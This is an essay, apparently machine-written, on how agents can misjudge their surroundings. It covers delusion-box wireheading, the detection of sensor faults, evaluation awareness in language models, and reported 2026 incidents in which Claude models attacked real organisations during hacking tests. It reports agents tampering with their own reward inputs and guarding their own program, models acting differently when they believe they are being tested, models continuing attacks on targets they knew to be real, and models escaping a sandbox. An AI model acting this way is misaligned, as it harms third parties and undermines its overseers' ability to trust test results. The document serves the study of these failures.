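*Banshee* (2026) examines how sound can make a stabilised camera switch to tracking the wrong target, and reviews possible defences. Foam or metal fabric can block some of the sound, but they add weight and cost, and a loud enough sound may still get through. Better filters and amplifiers reduce the unwanted signal inside the sensor. Sampling at irregular intervals makes a vibration less likely to look like steady motion, because the samples no longer fall at the same point in each cycle.

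Software can predict what the motion sensor should show and raise an alarm if the reading is very different from the prediction. It can also compare the sensor with others. For example, if the gyroscope registers a turn while the camera's picture stays still, one of them is probably wrong. But stabilised cameras often lack the extra sensors for such comparisons, and an attacker may be able to interfere with those too.

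If a lidar has kept only a list of false distances after a flood of stray pulses, no later processing can repair its output, because of the data-processing inequality. "Neural Reconstruction" therefore proposes working from the full waveform, the record of how much light arrived at each moment, which may still contain traces of the real reflections that the list leaves out.

### The delusion box

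An agent that can act on the world can also act on its own sensors. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked when an ideal agent would do this on purpose. They imagined a *delusion box*, a device that sits between the agent and the rest of the world and runs any program the agent chooses. At first the box passes on every observation unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to substitute any others.

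Ring and Orseau considered four agents modelled on AIXI, which differ in what they try to achieve:

| Agent | What it tries to maximise | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observations | Sets the reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Quickly observing that it has reached its goal | Shows itself the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Shows itself something predictable |
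| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible worlds it rules out | Does not use the box consistently |

They calculated when the first agent would start. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having a working box, and let r be the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that it expects if it has a box but doesn't use it.

1. If it uses the box, it expects a reward of at least P.
2. If it doesn't, it expects at most Pr + (1 − P), even if it would get the full reward in a world without a box.
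3. The first is larger once P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that would otherwise get half the maximum reward therefore starts using the box by the time it is about 67% sure that the box works.

This agent need not believe anything false. It knows what program it has given the box, and it can alter the reward while leaving the rest of its observations intact. More accurate information about the world wouldn't stop it from altering the reward, because it was designed to maximise a number in its observations. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do lose information about the world, because they have to replace their observations.

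The knowledge-seeking agent has no such reason to use the box. Suppose it knows about the box, and eight equally likely worlds could lie beyond the box. If the agent makes the box show a picture it chose, it will see that picture in all eight worlds, so it learns nothing about which one it is in. If it instead looks at the world and sees something that would happen in only four of them, it rules out the other four.

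Ring and Orseau present their conclusions as statements supported by arguments, not as theorems. Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent strictly covers only an agent that already knows its environment, but they expect one that is still learning to behave the same way. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that the argument may fail if the box can produce truly random observations. Each new burst of static would then rule out many deterministic worlds, so the agent might watch it forever. In 2013 Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter proposed an agent that values observations by how much they change its beliefs. Such an agent would lose interest in static once it learned that the static was random.

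In the second part of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's program as well. The reinforcement-learning agent could then lose its maximum reward, because a changed program might stop supplying it. In a simplified case, they argue that the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to preserve its own program. It still has to observe the outside world, but only to detect threats to that program.

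*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), by Bill Hibbard, proposes a different remedy, for agents designed to do something other than seek knowledge. The agent should value the state of the world it infers from its observations, not the observations themselves. For example, an agent that wants a warm room could hold a match under the thermometer. If its model is right, it knows the room will stay cold, so it gains nothing.

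The remedy depends on the accuracy of the agent's model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this but argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler problems, such as trying to dry its hair with a pistol. That is true of large errors, but a model could be good enough for ordinary tasks and still be wrong about the agent's own thermometer.

### How an agent could tell that its inputs have changed

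If something altered an agent's inputs as perfectly as Descartes' deceiver could, no observation would reveal the change. But ice, loose connectors and stray sounds usually leave some other source of information unchanged.

Suppose an agent puts the chance that its camera is faulty at 1 in 1,000. If the camera is faulty, its pictures conflict with the lidar 90% of the time. If it isn't, they conflict 1% of the time, perhaps because the lidar is wrong. A conflict raises the probability of a camera fault to only about 8%. If the pictures also conflict with a third sensor in an equally good, independent comparison, the probability rises to about 89%. The second comparison adds much less if the same cause could have affected both the lidar and the third sensor.

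The agent can also test a sensor with a signal whose correct result it already knows, as the physicists did when they measured OPERA's fibre again. If someone might be imitating signals from the world, the agent could make the test unpredictable. For instance, a lidar could stop sending pulses at random moments, and any reflections that still arrive can't be its own. The test fails if the imitator can detect the pause and stop their own laser quickly enough, and it shows only that something is interfering, not where the real objects are.

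These tests require a memory of what the sensor showed before, or of what the agent did to it. Orseau and Ring point out in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) that the environment can change this memory too. An agent that reprogrammed its delusion box and then lost the record of doing so would have to discover the change from its effects.

The agent can make such losses less likely by storing records where one event is unlikely to destroy them all. The flight recorders of Flight 447 lay on the ocean floor, 3,900 m down, for almost two years. They had stored both the false airspeeds and data from the inertial sensors, which the ice had not affected. Investigators could work out when the speeds were wrong by comparing the two.

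## How much an AI system can tell about its surroundings

A robot learns about its surroundings through cameras, force sensors and other physical devices. An AI system that answers e-mails or writes code receives only messages, such as instructions, files and the output of other programs. When either kind of system is wrong about its surroundings, the sensor readings or messages may have lacked the necessary information, or the system may have failed to use it.

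### Models that read images

The best current models match people on some visual tasks and do much worse on others. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on 55 sets of standard problems. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored highest of the six on every task in this table.

| Task (score out of 100) | GPT-6 Astra | People |
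|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions or from several views | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Locating a described object in three dimensions | 73.8 | 95.0 |

Astra also estimates distances less accurately than specialist models built for that single task. Its error was about 40% larger than the specialist's for distance, and 2.3 times as large for reconstructing scenes in three dimensions. The specialists also work from images, so the images evidently allow better estimates than Astra's. A specialist may also have learned more in training about what rooms usually look like, but that isn't the same as having a better sensor.

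Rasheed and colleagues asked Astra, working with an image generator, to brighten a dim photograph of a bowling alley. The result looked convincing, but it showed five pins instead of four, and the writing on a banner had changed. A specialist program brightened the same photograph faithfully. Although the light had been weak, the photograph still held enough information to count the pins.

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, collected 2,876 questions about images and kept a question only if three people, working independently, all got it right. Astra again did best of the eight models they tested, but it solved only 65.6% of the questions, even though a question counted as solved if any one of three attempts was correct. It solved only 27.5% of the counting questions. One image contained 106 rings of a certain colour, and the answers of four leading models ranged from 16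 to 171. Another contained a jagged speech bubble with the nonsense word "cirto". All four models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every attempt, apparently substituting a likely word for the letters in the image.

These scores don't measure how often models make mistakes in everyday use, because Su and colleagues removed questions that were easy for the models. That probably explains much of the difference between 27.5% on counting here and 82.7% in the other study. The people could also zoom in, but they answered correctly from the same images, so the images contained the necessary information.

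Training can greatly improve how much a model can tell from the same images. *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed models a scene, described how an object would move, and asked what would then be true, for instance whether the object would hide another one. On images of real tabletops, Astra scored 89.9% and people scored 77.2%. In simulated homes, Astra scored 60.2% and people scored 64.2%, though that human score is based on only 120 answers. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, scored 46.9% in the simulated homes. After training on similar questions from other simulated homes, it scored 76.3%, higher than both Astra and people.

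### When the camera doesn't show the cause

Some of a robot's errors come from its sensors. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot arm that sometimes dropped what it was lifting. They caused each failure by weakening the grip or by making the object heavier or more slippery, so they knew the correct cause every time. They then trained simple programs to identify the cause from one type of data at a time.

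A program using the force sensors in the wrist and gripper identified the cause correctly 98.6% of the time. The best program using the camera was correct 54.5% of the time, compared with about 35% for guessing. The size of the gap depends partly on the simulation, which never draws weight, friction or grip strength. A real camera might show a little more, such as fingers bending under a heavy load. Pathak and Krishna say they can't rule out a better image program. They found only that accuracy stopped improving across several increasingly capable ones.

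When the robot failed to find an object at all, a program could name the cause from images 91% of the time, because a dark room or an object in the way is visible. But six openly available models that read both images and text did no better on these failures than always guessing the most common cause. The order of the possible answers affected the models' choices more than the images did. In three of six comparisons, moving "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the beginning cut how often a model chose it from 78–100% to 0–6%. These models are much smaller than Astra, which may do better.

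Contact is hard to judge from video too. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether 13 models, all older than Astra, could tell if a robot had succeeded in its task. The best model averaged 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. No model scored above 60% on assembly tasks, where success may depend on whether a peg has gone all the way in. Cropping the video to the relevant area raised the best model's score by just over two percentage points, so the model had missed at least some of what the camera recorded.

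The errors therefore have different causes. A robot that can't tell from its camera why a cup slipped needs a force sensor, whereas a model that misreads "cirto" as "grito" needs better training or a better design. Both systems are still far from the limits set by noise and quantum mechanics.

### Agents whose only sensors are messages

An agent that receives only messages has no camera to compare them with. Suppose it wants to know whether it is at work in the real world or in a test that its developers have set up. Let m be everything it has received so far. By Bayes' rule,

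P(test | m) / P(real | m) = [P(test) / P(real)] × [P(m | test) / P(m | real)].

The left side is the odds that the agent is in a test, given the messages. The first ratio on the right is the odds it started with, and the second compares how likely the messages are in the two settings. If both settings produce the same messages with the same probabilities, the second ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. More reasoning can't help, because it uses the same messages. Even AIXI never changes the relative weights of two programs that produce the same percepts.

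The agent can also ask questions or try things out to learn which of two settings it is in. This helps if the settings would respond differently, but not if every possible action would get the same responses with the same probabilities in both.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that it is in a test, so the odds are 9 to 1. It then receives a message that is three times as likely in real use as in a test. The odds fall to 9 to 3, and its confidence that it is in a test falls to 75%. A second, independent message of the same strength would lower it to 50%. After six such messages, it would be about 1%.

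Developers make a test more realistic to bring the second ratio closer to 1. If it reaches 1, the agent can judge whether it is being tested only from how common tests are, which it usually has to guess.

Descartes faced a similar difficulty when he looked for a sign that he wasn't dreaming. He wanted certainty, but an agent can often act sensibly on odds of 99 to 1. Test makers also have limited time and money, and they usually leave some trace of their work. A model can look for inconsistencies, as Descartes finally proposed to do with dreams, but it would find none in a thorough enough test. An agent that mistakes the real world for a test can also do far more damage than a person who is dreaming.

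### How well models recognise tests

Most tests so far contain clues that they are tests. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's judgement, stated or acted on, that somebody is testing it. Researchers often measure the ability behind it by showing a model records of conversations and asking which ones come from tests. They report an AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

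*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, who used 1,000 records from 61 sources. The best of nine models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records in which a model used tools to carry out a task. Li and colleagues' own experiment used 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. They asked each of 12 models up to five yes-or-no questions about every record, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

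The models may be responding partly to features that have little to do with whether a conversation is a test. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, every model rated conversations as more lifelike when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies. All these conversations came from real use, yet which model had written the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in the ratings. The conversations came from public collections, which may differ from a company's actual traffic.

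As with camera faults, if tests are rare, most of the conversations that a model flags as tests will be real. For example, if one conversation in 100 is a test, and a model recognises 80% of tests but mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, then a conversation it flags has only about a 4% chance of being a test. A model that encountered mostly tests during development might assume that tests are much more common than they are in real use, and would then mistake real conversations for tests more often.

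Researchers also look inside models for a distinction between tests and real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that models represent the two differently without being trained to do so. The evidence comes from a *probe*, a simple program used to predict from a model's activations whether it is in a test or in real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the signal grew steadily with model size across 15 models, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found it in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

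A probe can show that a model contains the information without showing that the model uses it. But according to Li and colleagues, several teams, including Anthropic in its reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7, have altered these internal signals and found that this changed the models' behavior in ways that matter for safety. So at least some models use the signal.

### Recognising a test without saying so

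Developers often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it mentions being tested. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found such remarks in up to a third of some tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported that the rate had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a rise from 20% to 80% during training.

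These percentages come from different tests, so they can't be compared. Each rise could mean that the model got better at recognising tests, or only that it became more inclined to mention them. In Apollo's work, models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, although their behaviour didn't obviously suggest that they were unaware of being tested. Li and colleagues therefore treat such remarks as a lower limit on how often models recognise tests. For a similar reason, models' denials of injected concepts were weak evidence.

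Asking a model directly whether it is being tested can instead overstate its awareness, because the question suggests a possibility the model might not have considered while working. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as roughly an upper limit, but this assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that claims about a model's safety can mislead unless researchers specify which aspect of evaluation awareness they measured.

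A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes it look safer than it is. It may also behave worse if it treats the situation as a simulation in which its actions can't hurt anyone. If the situation is real, those actions could cause harm.

### Real companies mistaken for part of a test

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that three of its models had broken into the computer systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached a real target.

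In each test, a model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that everything was a simulation and that there was no internet access. The models did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, and neither company knew at the time that they had it.

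| Model | Sign that the setting was real | What the model concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't reach the fictional company, but found a company of the same name on the internet | That the company was real, though in two runs it decided that a real company must be part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It had to open accounts with outside services to publish a harmful software package | That this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but that it was in a simulation | Published the package, which ran on 15 real systems |
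| An unreleased research model | A computer it had broken into belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise | That the target was real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 gave two reasons for thinking it was in a simulation. It didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the security certificates for its connections, and the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine and the date was correct.

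Both reasons fail when one compares what the model would see in a real setting with what it would see in a simulated one. People use a model after its training data end, so it should expect to meet unfamiliar organisations and later dates in the real world. In 2026, nearly every real computer shows the year 2026. A simulation might show that year or another one, so the date was, if anything, slight evidence that the setting was real. Mythos 5 apparently compared what it saw with what it already knew, and treated any difference as a sign that the setting was fake. It never reconsidered, and when automatic security scanners started installing its package, it took them for actors in the exercise.

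The instructions were also evidence, and they were misleading. Suppose they made a model 99% sure it was in a simulation, and it then found evidence 50 times as likely in the real world as in a simulation. It would still be about 66% sure it was in a simulation. Anthropic says the models' belief was arguably reasonable, since realistic details are common in such tests. But a 34% chance of attacking a real company is a strong reason to stop.

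Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company was real and carried on, so mistaken belief doesn't explain everything that happened. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and found no sign of a model pursuing goals of its own. But Anthropic was judging its own products, and when it published the report it was still arranging an outside review by METR, which evaluates AI models. The research model was the newest of the three and the only one to stop, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions about newer models from three isolated cases.

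Anthropic had started its review because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several OpenAI models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Those models had used an unknown weakness in the software, whereas Anthropic's had an open connection. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) reported that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. This suggests that the agents knew they were in a test, but not that they thought Hugging Face was part of it.

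### What could help

One possible remedy is for the sender to authenticate messages with a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that the recipient can check with a matching public key. An agent could then be fairly sure that its instructions came from its operator and that nobody had changed them on the way.

A signed message can still be false. The statement that there was no internet access came from Anthropic, but it was false. The recipient also has to know whose key to trust. Security certificates are a form of authentication, but Mythos 5 took genuine ones as evidence of fakery because it didn't recognise who had issued them.

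Signatures also create a problem for testers. If a developer signs messages only in real use, the agent can infer from a missing signature that it is in a test. If she signs them in both settings, the agent can't use the signature to tell which setting it is in. Signing a list of the computers that the agent may access would be more useful, since the agent could obey the list without knowing whether it was in a test. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if they had been given clear instructions about which systems were allowed.

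An independent source of information can also help. When Pathak and Krishna gave their six models the robot's force readings as a few lines of text, four of them diagnosed failures better than the simple baseline for the first time. Asking a simulated person helped too. That person gave the right cause 80% of the time, and the models that asked were then right 70% to 81% of the time.

Whether the robot should ask a question depends on how often it is right without asking. In Pathak and Krishna's example, the right repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one costs 11, and a question costs 3.

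| Robot's own diagnosis is right | Expected cost of acting alone | Expected cost of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| 80% of the time | 3.0 | 4.8 |

If the robot is right less than about 59% of the time, it should ask. It has to decide this from measured accuracy, because the models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were correct. The models also did not ask less often when the penalty for asking was four times as large.

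If an agent receives only messages, those from seemingly independent sources may all pass through the same computer, and whoever controls that computer can alter them all. People can also share the agent's mistake. If one of the Claude models had asked whether it was connected to the internet, Anthropic or Irregular would probably have said no, because both believed it wasn't, though the question might have led someone to check.

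An agent can also act as if its setting may be real, without first settling whether it is. Let p be the probability that the setting is real, H the harm an action would do there, and B the benefit of the action if the setting is a test. Ignoring other effects, the action is worth taking only if

(1 − p)B > pH.

An agent that is 75% sure it is in a test should act only if the benefit of acting in a test is more than a third of the harm of acting in a real setting. If the harm would be 1,000 times the benefit, even a 0.1% chance that the setting is real is too much. Anthropic takes a similar view of Mythos 5, saying that the model's efforts to publish the package fell short of ideal behaviour regardless of what it believed about its surroundings. Test results are also a better guide to real use when a model behaves the same way in both settings.

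This policy has drawbacks too. These tests are meant to measure how well a model could carry out an attack, and they can't do that if it refuses every attack that might be real. If the model overestimates possible harms, it will also refuse a lot of useful work. And the rule has to govern the model's actions, since Opus 4.7 went on attacking a company it had correctly identified as real.

Developers can check whether a test machine is connected to the internet before the test begins, instead of leaving the model to work it out. Anthropic says that careful checks of this kind could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.
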